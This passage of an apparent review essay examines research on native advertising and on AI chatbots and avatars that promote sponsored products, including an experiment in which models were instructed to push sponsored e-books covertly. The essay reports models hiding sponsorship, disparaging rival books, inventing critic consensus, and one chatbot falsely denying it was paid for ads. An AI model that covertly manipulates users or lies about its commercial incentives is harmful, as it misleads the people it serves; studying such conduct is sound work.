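Eisend and colleagues then used the pooled correlations to model how disclosures work. Recognizing content as advertising improved memory for the brand but had almost no effect on attitudes to it (−.023, not significant). Understanding that the content was meant to persuade had a much larger negative effect on attitudes (−.326). This could explain why so many labels inform people without changing their minds, since a reader can recognize an article as advertising without thinking about what the advertiser wants from her. The model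 is only suggestive, because some of its correlations come from just three or four estimates, and the original experiments randomized the disclosure but not what people understood.

Openness about sponsorship can help the advertiser. Amazeen and Wojdynski found that readers were most receptive to the bank's article when they thought the publisher was open about its commercial nature. In *Consumer Responses to Covert Marketing Communications* (2022), an experiment with 600 US adults, the label "advertisement" made the sponsorship seem more transparent than "brand voice" did, which improved opinions of the advertisement. In *Moving towards transparency for native advertisements on news websites* (Krouwer, Poels and Paulussen, 2019), more detailed labels likewise made native advertisements seem more transparent and credible. A clear label can give readers reason for both suspicion and trust,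 and these effects may partly cancel out.

### What people do when the stakes are real

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires. In *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, Sahni and Nair (2016) instead observed what people did on Zomato, a restaurant-search app where restaurants can pay to appear among the search results. Their experiment ran for about six weeks in 2014 and involved 265,975 users and 622 advertising restaurants.

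The researchers randomly varied whether users saw the paid listings and how the app labeled them. Some users saw paid listings without a label. Others saw a typical label, either "Ad" on a yellow background or "Sponsored". Another group saw paid listings with a bold yellow highlight.

Sahni and Nair reasoned that an advertisement deceives people if they would have acted differently with full information. They used the highlighted listings to represent full information. Users who see typical labels should behave like users who see no label if the typical labels deceive, and like users who see the highlighted listings if the typical labels work.

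Advertising increased visits to a restaurant's page in the app by 41 percent and calls to the restaurant by 67 percent, compared with no advertising. The number of calls did not differ detectably between typical and highlighted labels, or between "Ad" and "Sponsored". But restaurants received more calls when their ads had a typical label than when they had no label, the opposite of what one would expect if advertisers profited from hiding the payment.

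Almost all the extra calls came from users who saw the advertisement, kept searching and later reached the restaurant through its ordinary, unpaid listing, so mistaken clicks on paid listings do not explain the increase. These users seem to have treated the advertisement as a suggestion worth checking. Sahni and Nair suggest that paying to advertise can signal quality, which would work only if people know that the restaurant paid.

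This is the best evidence that native advertising can persuade people without deceiving them, but a yellow highlight fully informs only people who understand what it means. If many users misread both kinds of label, they would also behave the same way with either one. This is less likely because users responded differently to labeled and unlabeled listings, so at least some must have noticed the typical label and taken it into account.

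The setting is also unusually favorable because someone searching for a restaurant wants to see restaurants. A paid listing imitates only another listing, while a sponsored article imitates independent reporting. Sahni and Nair caution that people may respond differently to paid articles on news sites.

In *Native advertising in online news*, Aribarg and Schwartz compared native ads with display ads in online and field experiments, using click records, eye tracking and surveys. In the same position on a news page, native ads attracted more clicks than display ads because they looked more like the surrounding editorial content. Display ads drew more visual attention, made the brand easier to recognize and made the website seem more trustworthy.

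The resemblance to news did affect behavior here, so this finding does not support the reassuring result from Zomato. It does not establish that readers were deceived, either. Some may knowingly click on a native advertisement because the topic interests them, and others may realize their mistake as soon as the page opens. A click is also weak evidence of whether the article persuaded them.

### Unrecognized and misled

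Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that their measure may have missed some people who recognized the bank's article as an advertisement, so the true share may be higher than 9 percent. Some participants may have taken "advertising" to mean banners and answered no, even though they knew that the bank had paid for the article.

Others may have noticed the label and forgotten it a few minutes later. When the researchers asked which of five news organizations had published the article, only 27 percent of those who had seen the Vox page picked Vox.

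More direct questions give lower estimates of confusion. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed 598 internet users a blog containing an advertisement in the form of an article, labeled "sponsored content", and asked who had written it. Sahni and Nair report that 27 percent thought a reporter or editor had, a substantial minority but far fewer than nine in ten. The two studies used different articles and audiences, so the wording of the question probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

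US law also separates failing to recognize an advertisement from being harmed by it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material. A practice is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's conduct or decision about a product (FTC policy of 1983, quoted in Orhun, 2016). In December 2015 the FTC issued guidelines for advertisements whose format disguises them as something else. Under these guidelines, any disclosure must be "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous" to correct the impression that the format creates.

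How few people recognize an ad is relevant to whether its format is likely to mislead, but it doesn't show whether they would have chosen differently had they known it was an ad. Zomato users apparently would not have. This is less clear for sponsored news, partly because the FTC also considers how people respond to the ad itself. If a reader opens an article only because she thinks it is journalism, a clear label might have changed that decision.

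She may also get a one-sided view of the subject. Advertisements often leave out unfavorable information, as Amazeen points out, and a reader who takes one for a news article may assume that she has the whole story. Someone who reads a bank's account of mobile banking may never learn what the bank left out, whereas a diner soon finds out whether an advertised restaurant is any good. Researchers would have to compare her beliefs with those of someone who read the same article knowing that the bank had paid for it to tell whether the format misled her.

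## Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

A news site can put a label above a sponsored article, but a chatbot can mix paid and unpaid advice in the same sentence. The chatbot that answers the runner's question also chooses which shoes to mention and how to describe them. It can connect the sponsored shoe to her sore knee and, if she asks about a rival brand, give her reasons to doubt that brand.

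### Five ways to recommend an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 US e-book readers each choose one book from a catalog of 5,495 popular titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers' software secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. A person unaffected by sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

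One group used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups chatted with an AI assistant that showed a row of five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The assistant ran on one of five models, assigned at random. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

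In the neutral chat, every book kept its catalog description. In the other three chats, the model wrote the descriptions itself and had instructions to push people strongly toward the sponsored book. These three differed in how open they were:

- In the persuasive chat, the model had orders never to mention sponsorship or its intent to persuade.
- In the labeled chat, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label marked those books.
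- In the covert chat, the model also had to keep participants from noticing any persuasion, for example by making all descriptions about equally long.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

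| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labeled chat | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Covert chat | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers tested the labeled and covert chats in a second study in February 2026, about two weeks after the other three conditions. Comparisons between the studies therefore depend on the participants being similar, which is plausible because the researchers recruited both groups the same way.

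### What the chat format added

Moving from the search page to the neutral chat raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −3.9 to 12.7). This increase was not statistically significant, but a modest effect of the format is still possible. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by another 34.4 points (interval 25.4 to 43.3).

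People rated their experience with the neutral chatbot 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the search page, but this preference did not clearly benefit the sponsored books. This is some evidence that a pleasant interface is not enough to make people choose whatever it shows first. It is weaker evidence about agents that people like and that also promote particular products, because the neutral chatbot did not recommend any book over the others.

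The neutral and persuasive chats also differed in who wrote the book descriptions. A model that can tailor a description to a user's request can probably make any book sound more appealing than a catalog does. But if the model had promoted all five books equally, the sponsored one would have had no advantage, so the large effect must come mainly from unequal treatment.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models within any condition. In the persuasive chat, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6 percent with GPT-5.2 to 67.9 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment shows that all five models could persuade, but with only about 80 participants for each combination of model and condition, it could easily have missed real differences in how persuasive they were.

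### The missing combination

The paper's main comparison is between the persuasive chat (61.2 percent) and the search page (22.4 percent). These conditions differ in both the interface and the instruction to persuade, and the paper reports no results for one combination of these two factors.

| | No instruction to persuade | Instruction to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| **Search page** | 22.4% | Not tested |
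| **Chat** | 26.8% | 61.2% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness, rather than the conversational format, mainly drives the effect. Their data support this insofar as the format did little on its own, but the format could still make persuasion more effective. A user might trust advice more when it arrives in a conversation, or might be too busy replying to question it.

The results so far don't show whether persuasion is more effective in a chat, because the researchers didn't put the same persuasive descriptions on the search page. If they had, and 57 percent of people had then chosen a sponsored book, persuasion would have added about 34 points, as it did in the chat, and the chat format would not have made it more effective. If only 40 percent had chosen one, persuasion would have added about 18 points on the search page, making it roughly twice as effective in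 the chat.

The missing condition would not be hard to build, because the models' instructions were to persuade users through the book descriptions, which a search page can also display. The main difficulty is that the models drew on what people had told them in conversation, and a search query usually reveals less. An experiment that tests both instructions in both interfaces, with the text kept as similar as possible, would show whether chat lowers resistance to persuasion.

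### Labels and concealment

The warning and the labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, from 17.9 to 35.1 percent, but more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 points lower than in the persuasive chat condition, a difference that was not statistically significant (interval −15.2 to 3.8). Labels on chatbot recommendations may therefore have a worthwhile effect that this experiment was too small to establish, but they are unlikely to undo most of the persuasion. Labels on other sponsored content, such as native advertisements, also raise recognition more than they change people's intentions.

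One reason may be that a label identifies the sponsored product but not the tactic used to promote it. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller learns that someone paid to promote it, but not that the chatbot gave the other four thrillers deliberately dull descriptions. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that participants noticed the label but did not use it to judge what the chatbot told them. The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

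In the covert chat, detection accuracy fell to 9.5 percent and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7 percent. That share was still 13.8 points higher than in the neutral chat, so the covert model influenced many people while few noticed. But it persuaded far fewer people than the less covert models did.

In one randomized study, the labeled chat was 14.8 points more persuasive than the covert chat, the opposite of what we would expect if these chatbots worked mainly by escaping notice. This is probably because a model has to give up some of its strongest tactics to stay hidden. In the persuasive chat, models tailored their descriptions to the user's tastes 65 points more often for sponsored books than for others, compared with 33 points in the covert chat. Differences in tactics and language statistically accounted for more than 90 percent of the gap in persuasion between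 these two chats, though this estimate is imprecise.

The comparison between the persuasive and labeled chats better isolates the effect of concealment, because the models used almost the same tactics in both. The estimated benefit of hiding sponsorship was about 6 points, but there may be no benefit.

### Noticing bias and naming the book

A low detection score can mean that people noticed nothing or that they suspected the wrong books, and Salvi and colleagues distinguished between the two.

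| Condition | Noticed any bias | Accuracy among those who did |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chat | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labeled chat | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Covert chat | 14.6% | 68.0% |

In the persuasive chat, the overall score was 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9 percent. Most people did not notice a bias. Those who did usually knew which books the model had favored, which suggests that the bias was visible to people who looked for it.

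The search page shows how much suspicion the question alone produces. About one person in nine reported a bias there, but their accuracy was close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Some reports in the persuasive chat were probably guesses too, but the high accuracy there suggests that most were not.

The question about "bias" is a poor measure of recognition in the labeled chat. The researchers had warned everyone in this group, yet only 39.9 percent reported a bias. Some of the others may have missed or forgotten the warning, but some may have known that the chatbot was promoting certain books and not considered that a bias. The true share who recognized the persuasion is therefore probably higher than 35.1 percent. Asking directly which books were sponsored would have given a better estimate.

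Comparing whole groups also does not show whether the people who noticed the promotion were the ones who resisted it. Some may have noticed it only when asked about it in the survey.

### Talking down the alternatives

The researchers sorted the models' tactics into 11 types, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. They had three AI models code all 1,207 conversations from the three chats with persuasion, and counted a tactic only if all three models agreed. The table covers the most common tactics. The middle column shows how much more often the persuasive chat used each tactic in the sponsored book's favor. The last column shows how much more likely people were to choose a sponsored book when the model used the tactic entirely one-sidedly than when it treated all books alike. An asterisk marks associations that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

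| Tactic | Gap in use (percentage points) | Associated change in choosing a sponsored book (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | 96 | −8.0 |
| Matching the book to the user's tastes | 65 | 11.8* |
| Caveats and warnings about other books | 55 | 20.9* |
| Praise that the catalog could not confirm | 43 | 4.3 |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of other books | 42 | 18.9* |
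| Appeals to popularity | 33 | −2.6 |

Disparaging the alternatives predicted choices better than praising the sponsored book did. This could help explain why so few people noticed the persuasion. Most people have learned from advertisements to be wary of superlatives. A remark that a rival book is slow in the middle sounds more like honest criticism, and a dull description of that book hardly seems like a tactic.

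The evidence for this is only correlational, however. The researchers randomized the instructions, but the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation. When the sponsored book suited a request best, a model may have been more likely to describe it as the best fit and add caveats about the others, but the user would also have been more likely to pick that book regardless of these tactics. Praise is also hard to assess because the models praised sponsored books almost every time, leaving few conversations without praise for comparison. When Salvi and colleagues added measures of language, such as the length of the descriptions, no single tactic remained significant after correction.

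Some of this behavior was manipulation as well as persuasion because it misrepresented the books. The models sometimes invented a consensus among critics or readers that the catalog did not support. Claims that contradicted the catalog, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 points more common for sponsored books. Selective caveats are harder to classify because each may be true, even if together they misrepresent the choice.

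### What people did after the debriefing

Before learning the purpose of the study, participants could keep their book or trade it for a dollar. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues think this means the models really convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with a chatbot should have readily taken the money.

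That reading is plausible, but the experiment gave people little reason to regret being steered. The sponsored books came from the same lists of popular titles as the others, and the software retrieved them in response to each person's request. Someone steered from one suitable thriller to another probably lost very little. Most people also preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few can have felt strongly about the book they chose.

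Participants then learned which books were sponsored and could choose again. In the persuasive chat, the share who kept their book fell from 37.6 to 32.4 percent. Twenty-six people gave up the book for the dollar and five did the reverse, so about one in six of those who had kept the book changed their minds. The decline was almost the same in the labeled chat (5.0 points) and the covert chat (5.2 points), but smaller in the neutral chat (3.2 points) and on the search page (1.2 points), where it was not significant.

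Salvi and colleagues had predicted no change and interpret the declines as reactance. People in the labeled chat reacted as strongly as those whose chatbot had hidden the sponsorship, and the researchers infer that they learned more from the debriefing than from the labels. The debriefing also presented the study as one about manipulation by AI, so some participants may have responded to that judgment rather than to any new fact about the book.

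The researchers acknowledge four limits. Participants did not spend their own money, they chose only e-books, and they shopped only once. The sponsored products were also chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser could promote products to the users most likely to want them and might persuade more people.

The chatbots probably also looked more persuasive than they would be elsewhere because the researchers asked participants not to look up the books online, to keep the information the same for everyone. Shoppers at home can read reviews before they buy, as users of the restaurant app Zomato did when they kept searching after seeing an advertisement. The effect could be much smaller for expensive purchases, since people have more reason to check those.

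### Ads written into the answer

Participants in the e-book study knew they were shopping, which may have reminded them that someone wanted to sell them something. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead placed ads in conversations about other things. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 US adults that the study was about its personality. Participants used it for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter.

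For each conversation, the system identified the topic and randomly picked one of ten relevant products, to imitate an auction between advertisers. It also inferred the user's age, interests and personality from the chat. The model worked the product into its reply as subtly as it could. One group saw no ads, one saw ads without labels, and one saw the same kind of ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the other half used the weaker GPT-3.5.

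Between 67 and 88 percent of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer realized that these were advertisements. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Chatbots without ads also name well-known brands, so the mistake is reasonable, and a brand name is only a weak sign of advertising.

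About half of the people shown labeled ads did not notice the "Sponsored" link, and only four clicked on it. Many readers of sponsored news articles also miss labels in plain view. People may have missed the link partly because it was small and they were not warned in advance.

Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with ads than without them, especially when the ads were unlabeled. Some mistook the product links for references. The ads seem to have benefited from the trust people place in answers that cite sources, much as sponsored articles can benefit from trust in journalism. The result is tentative, since each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 people. Ads did not give GPT-3.5 the same advantage.

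The experiment provides little evidence that the ads sold anything. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), a popular account of the work, reports that many participants felt the AI had affected their decisions. But the influence participants described included baking tips and meal plans, and some of the people who described it had seen no ads. These answers show that people follow a chatbot's advice, which makes chatbots attractive to advertisers, but they do not measure the effect of advertising.

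About 18 participants asked the chatbot about its advertising, and most of them wanted it to remove the ads. One asked whether the chatbot received money for advertising, was told that it did not, and later complained that it had lied. Being able to question a chatbot could be a useful defense, since readers cannot question a sponsored article. But this works only if the chatbot answers truthfully, and the operator, who has a motive to sell, controls how it answers. In the e-book study, the persuasive chatbot was explicitly instructed to keep the sponsorship secret.

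Ads can also end up in text that users pass on as their own. While helping someone with a cover letter for a teaching job, the chatbot wrote that the applicant's creative hobbies included using the design tool Canva. An applicant who missed this would have advertised Canva to a prospective employer.

Once the researchers asked about advertising directly, many participants called it intrusive or manipulative. These reactions may partly reflect the questions, and also how often the ads appeared, because the system inserted one whenever a reply was even remotely relevant to the product. Less frequent ads would annoy users less and might be even harder to spot.

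### Where chatbots show ads in late 2026

The commercial incentive for such advertising is already large. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ad program covers 89 countries and had reached an annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August.

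Unlike Tang and colleagues, OpenAI does not currently have the model write ads into its answers. According to EconoTimes, one system writes ChatGPT's reply and a separate one selects the ads. The ad system still uses the conversation, turning the context into search queries and using a language model to interpret the chat and suggest possible ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the system infers what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction for the placement.

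If the reply really is independent of the advertiser, ChatGPT is closer to the neutral chat in the e-book study than to the persuasive one. The 61.2 percent figure therefore measures what a chatbot can do when its operator tells it to sell, not the effect of ChatGPT's current ads. An ad chosen based on a conversation may still persuade better than the neutral chat did, because the study picked its sponsored books at random.

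In October 2026, OpenAI introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (Osmundson, 2026) describes this as a US test, and *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the ads fill the processing time between prompts. OpenAI's example shows a grocer's product pictures with a "Learn more" button. Such an ad should be easier to recognize because it looks different from an answer and because a user who is waiting has attention to spare, unlike someone playing an advergame.

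In the other format, an ad opens a chat with an agent sponsored by a business. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that OpenAI is testing such ads. A user who has just clicked on an ad is more likely to know whose agent she is talking to than someone who meets an ad in the middle of an answer, but all the replies she then gets come from the sponsored agent. The closest match in the e-book study is the labeled chat, in which 55.5 percent of people chose a sponsored book despite the warning. The match is imperfect because a shopper may expect a company's own agent to favor its products, whereas the labeled chatbot was presented as a general shopping assistant.

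Other companies are combining ads with AI answers. The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that advertising is moving into Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT. Google's AI-written search summaries have carried ads since 2024. In 2024, Tang and colleagues noted that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's chatbot platform Poe used people's chat histories to personalize ads.

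A company can change how it separates ads from answers, and users cannot check how it does so. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial objectives and have independent auditors examine a model's instructions. Their results support such rules more strongly than they support labels alone, because removing the instruction to persuade made a far larger difference than disclosing it.

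### How well software detects blended ads

Software might be able to spot ads that people overlook. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on AI-generated answers to search queries. Some of the answers contained ads that language models had inserted. The researchers tested the detectors on ads in styles absent from the training data and on ads written by newer models. Each style was overt or covert and appealed to reason or emotion.

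The best detector, which examined each answer word by word, found 99.8 percent of ads like those in its training data. It found 98.9 percent of the covert, rational ads written by newer models, and about 99.5 percent of the answers it flagged contained an ad. Simpler detectors that would run easily on a phone or laptop did much worse on these newer ads. One of them, a random forest, went from finding 91.4 percent of ads to finding 43.0 percent. Covert ads were harder to find than overt ones for every detector, just as the covert chatbot was harder for people to catch.

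These figures come from ads that a model had added to a finished answer, usually by naming a product and its qualities. Ads may be harder to detect if advertisers influence the whole answer. Heineking and colleagues describe proposed auctions in which advertisers would bid to change the probability of each next word, so the ad would not be a separate passage.

The tactics that best predicted choices in the e-book study would also be hard for such software to catch. A flat description of a rival book promotes nothing, and a caveat about its pacing may be accurate. A detector that checks a single answer cannot determine whether the model would have described the rival the same way without a sponsor. To test this, an auditor could give the chatbot the same requests with and without the sponsor's instructions and compare how it describes the unsponsored products.

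## Avatars, voices and robots

The chatbots that promoted e-books had neither a face nor a voice. Embodiment means giving an agent a visible or physical form, often with a voice. People who like a talking avatar might also view its message more favorably, or the avatar might remind them of a salesperson and put them on guard. The experiments so far support both possibilities.

### A beluga whale that recommends refills

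Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 US adults to six groups. Four groups spoke aloud with an avatar about sustainable shopping:

- A beluga whale described how the Arctic was changing and connected people's purchases to its home and pod.
- A likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg appealed to moral example and collective action.
- A likeness of the actress Emma Watson offered warm encouragement.
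- A generic avatar, an unnamed woman with no special expertise, chatted about everyday choices.

The fifth group typed to a text chatbot with a similarly ordinary, unnamed persona, and the sixth had no conversation. The avatars were static pictures in a softened, slightly cartoonish style, with synthetic voices. All five agents had the same facts about packaging, and each conversation had to last at least five minutes.

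Before and after the conversation, participants did a simulated shopping task in which they chose one product from each of four pairs (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit). The products in a pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. The score, from 0 to 4, was the number of products chosen that had less packaging. Nobody paid for or received anything.

The differences in the table are adjusted for people's starting scores and personal characteristics, so they do not exactly match the differences between the average changes.

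| Group | Average change in score | Difference from no conversation (95% confidence interval) | Difference from text chatbot (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) | 0.51 (0.23 to 0.80) |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | 0.60 (0.32 to 0.89) |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.50 (0.22 to 0.80) |
| Generic avatar | +0.94 | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.67) |
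| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | – |
| No conversation | +0.57 | – | – |

Every avatar outperformed the text chatbot, which did no better than no conversation. The generic avatar's advantage of 0.40 products would result if four in ten people switched one more of their four choices. The four avatars did not differ significantly, so a famous face or an endangered habitat does not seem necessary for the effect, although with about 95 people per group, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

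People who had no conversation also improved, by 0.57 products, probably because the questionnaire and the repeated task drew their attention to packaging. About 60 percent of the generic avatar's raw gain would therefore have occurred without the avatar.

The chatbot's failure is surprising, since text chatbots persuaded many people in the e-book study. Their instructions may explain the difference, because those chatbots were told to push a product and this one was told to have a neutral, everyday conversation. The experiment shows that embodiment can help a mild appeal that does nothing in text. It leaves open whether embodiment would add anything to a text chatbot instructed to persuade, which matters more for manipulation.

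### Outcomes that did not move

The avatars' effect was narrow. No agent detectably changed how much of a study bonus people said they would donate to a climate cause. Differences from the group that had no conversation ranged from −2.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The agents also had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share climate information, support for climate policy, denial of climate problems or sense that climate change is far away.

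On a seven-point scale of general environmental attitudes, only the beluga group scored significantly higher than people who had no conversation (by 0.36 points). The generic avatar group did not differ significantly from the chatbot group (0.11 points, interval −0.08 to 0.29).

The conversations and the shopping task a few minutes later both dealt with packaging. An avatar may have made the lesson easier to remember, or it may have made people keener to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge both possibilities. The lack of any effect on donations makes the second explanation harder to dismiss, because choosing a soap on a screen, unlike donating, costs nothing.

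About two months later, 287 people (49.8 percent) returned and repeated the task before having another conversation. The beluga group still chose 0.66 more products with less packaging than the group without a conversation (interval 0.22 to 1.10). The difference for the generic avatar was 0.26 (interval −0.24 to 0.76). The beluga's lead over the average of the other avatars was not quite significant (0.33, interval −0.01 to 0.66), so the result does not establish that it was more memorable.

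The people who returned were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who did not, which limits how widely the result applies. Dropout probably did not favor any one group, since between 46 and 55 percent of each group returned. A bigger problem is that some participants had another session with their assigned agent in August, between the two main sessions, and a software fault lost many of the records. The follow-up therefore measures the effect of a series of conversations and cannot show that a single five-minute chat with a whale changes choices two months later.

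### Weaker defenses or a stronger appeal

Comparing the generic avatar with the chatbot is the best test of embodiment because the two had similar personas and instructions. But the avatar group saw a face, heard a voice and spoke instead of typing, and any of these could have caused the difference. Researchers could vary the face alone with software like that in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026), which adds an avatar to an existing voice AI.

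Speaking instead of typing may itself affect how users respond to an agent. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analyzed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Students who spoke used more words, repeated themselves more and explored a wider range of ideas than students who typed. Someone who talks at length about her shampoo bottles may think of her own reasons to buy refills, in which case the avatar's face and voice would explain little of her decision.

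The agents' words also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while the avatars spoke through a service from the voice company ElevenLabs. According to an automated classification, which nobody checked against human judgments, the generic avatar appealed to ordinary personal experience in 10.3 percent of the passages analyzed and the chatbot in 2.0 percent. Part of the 0.40 may therefore come from what the agents said rather than from interface framing.

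Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did not measure whether people recognized that the agent was trying to persuade them. People may have taken the avatar for pleasant company and never thought of objections, or they may have known what it was doing and found the appeal more vivid when they heard it spoken. Either explanation would fit the same shopping choices, so the experiment cannot distinguish weaker defenses from a stronger appeal.

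After the shopping task, participants rated their agent's attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise. The generic avatar and the chatbot had the same average credibility, 4.69 out of 7, and almost the same scores on all three parts. Greater appeal or trustworthiness is therefore unlikely to explain why the generic avatar outperformed the chatbot. The beluga scored higher (5.32), and credibility statistically accounted for about a quarter of its advantage over the chatbot. That estimate is correlational, and people who had just changed their choices may have rated the beluga more generously as a result.

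Research on human speakers suggests that a voice can strengthen an appeal without hiding the intent to persuade. In four experiments by Van Zant and Berger (2019), speakers who tried to persuade by changing features of their voice, such as pitch and volume, influenced listeners' attitudes and choices. The results suggested that this influence did not depend on listeners failing to notice the attempt.

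A moving avatar could also use tactics that people do not notice. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite earlier research in which a virtual agent became more persuasive by mimicking people, who did not detect the mimicry. The whale in this experiment was a still picture and could not mimic gestures, so the results may understate how persuasive more lifelike avatars can be.

### Robots that seem less sincere

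Robots in shops provide the clearest evidence that a humanlike form can backfire. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (Lee and Yi, 2025) reports five experiments on how the type of salesclerk, the clerk's persuasive intent and a robot's appearance affect the clerk's social presence, roughly the feeling of dealing with another social being. In persuasion settings, humanlike robots seemed less sincere, which affected customers' attitudes and behavior.

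Companies usually want social presence because it can make automated service feel warmer. Lee and Yi argue that it also affects how customers use their persuasion knowledge. A plain machine that recommends a shampoo may seem like a talking shelf label, but a robot with a face that leans in to recommend it resembles a salesclerk, and most customers have dealt with salesclerks.

Lower perceived sincerity would be expected if people were using persuasion knowledge, as the observers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments did, but it doesn't directly measure whether they recognized a persuasion attempt. A customer may find a robot's friendliness fake because she doubts that a machine can feel friendly, whether or not she considers that it is there to sell her something.

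Lee and Yi also examined persuasion knowledge, but as a lasting trait rather than as recognition of a particular sales pitch.

### Text and voice assistants

*Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as interactive websites and that voice assistants were about as persuasive as text chatbots. Unlike the beluga study, Ischen's experiments measured persuasion knowledge.

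In the comparison of text with voice, also published as *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), 450 people used an assistant that communicated by text, by voice, or by voice with the conversation also displayed as text. People recognized the intent to sell to the same extent with text and voice. Their attitudes to the brand and willingness to consider buying it were also similar, but they remembered more about the brand after reading.

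People found the text assistant more humanlike than the voice assistant, contrary to what Ischen expected. This may be because the synthetic voice kept reminding them that they were talking to a machine, while with text they could imagine a person. People who found the assistant more humanlike had better attitudes to the brand.

Voice also took more mental effort, and people who reported more effort tended to show more persuasion knowledge and like the brand less. This seems to contradict the idea that a busy person is less guarded, but the effort may be of a different kind. A player dodging obstacles in an advergame is distracted from the advertising, while someone concentrating on a spoken recommendation is attending to the sales pitch itself.

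In a model like this, the total effect of voice is the sum of its direct effect and its indirect effects, such as those through effort and human-likeness. Both of these indirect effects favored text, yet voice and text were about equally persuasive overall. Either the indirect effects were too small to show up in the total, which fits Ischen's description of the path through effort, or another feature of voice offset them. The experiment also did not vary effort directly, so suspicion might have made people listen harder, rather than effort making them suspicious.

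Ischen's comparisons of chatbots with websites complicate the idea that enjoyment lowers resistance. People enjoyed the chatbots more, and those who enjoyed them more had better attitudes and were more willing to follow a recommendation. But the chatbots also felt more like a two-way exchange, and people who felt this more strongly had worse attitudes to the recommended brand. Adding humanlike visual, identity or conversational cues to a chatbot made people somewhat more likely to follow its advice, because it seemed more human.

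In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, by Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, people used a virtual assistant repeatedly over 15 days. According to Ischen's thesis, their trust in the assistant and attitudes to the brand stayed fairly stable, so familiarity did not seem to make them more guarded.

### Recognized most and followed most

An earlier experiment found that recognition was higher with text. Voorveld and Araujo (2020), in *How social cues in virtual assistants influence concerns and persuasion*, asked 180 people to imagine that they were cooking for eight friends and had asked a virtual assistant which chocolate to buy for a dessert. The assistant recommended an invented brand, Veraca. Some participants saw the recommendation as text in a picture of a phone. Others heard it in a synthetic female voice, with a picture of a phone or a smart speaker.

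Four questions measured persuasion knowledge, such as whether the recommendation felt like an ad and whether Veraca had paid for it. Both rows of the table use seven-point scales.

| | Text on a phone | Voice on a phone | Voice from a smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | 5.57 | 5.08 | 5.35 |
| Willingness to follow the recommendation | 4.63 | 4.47 | 3.97 |

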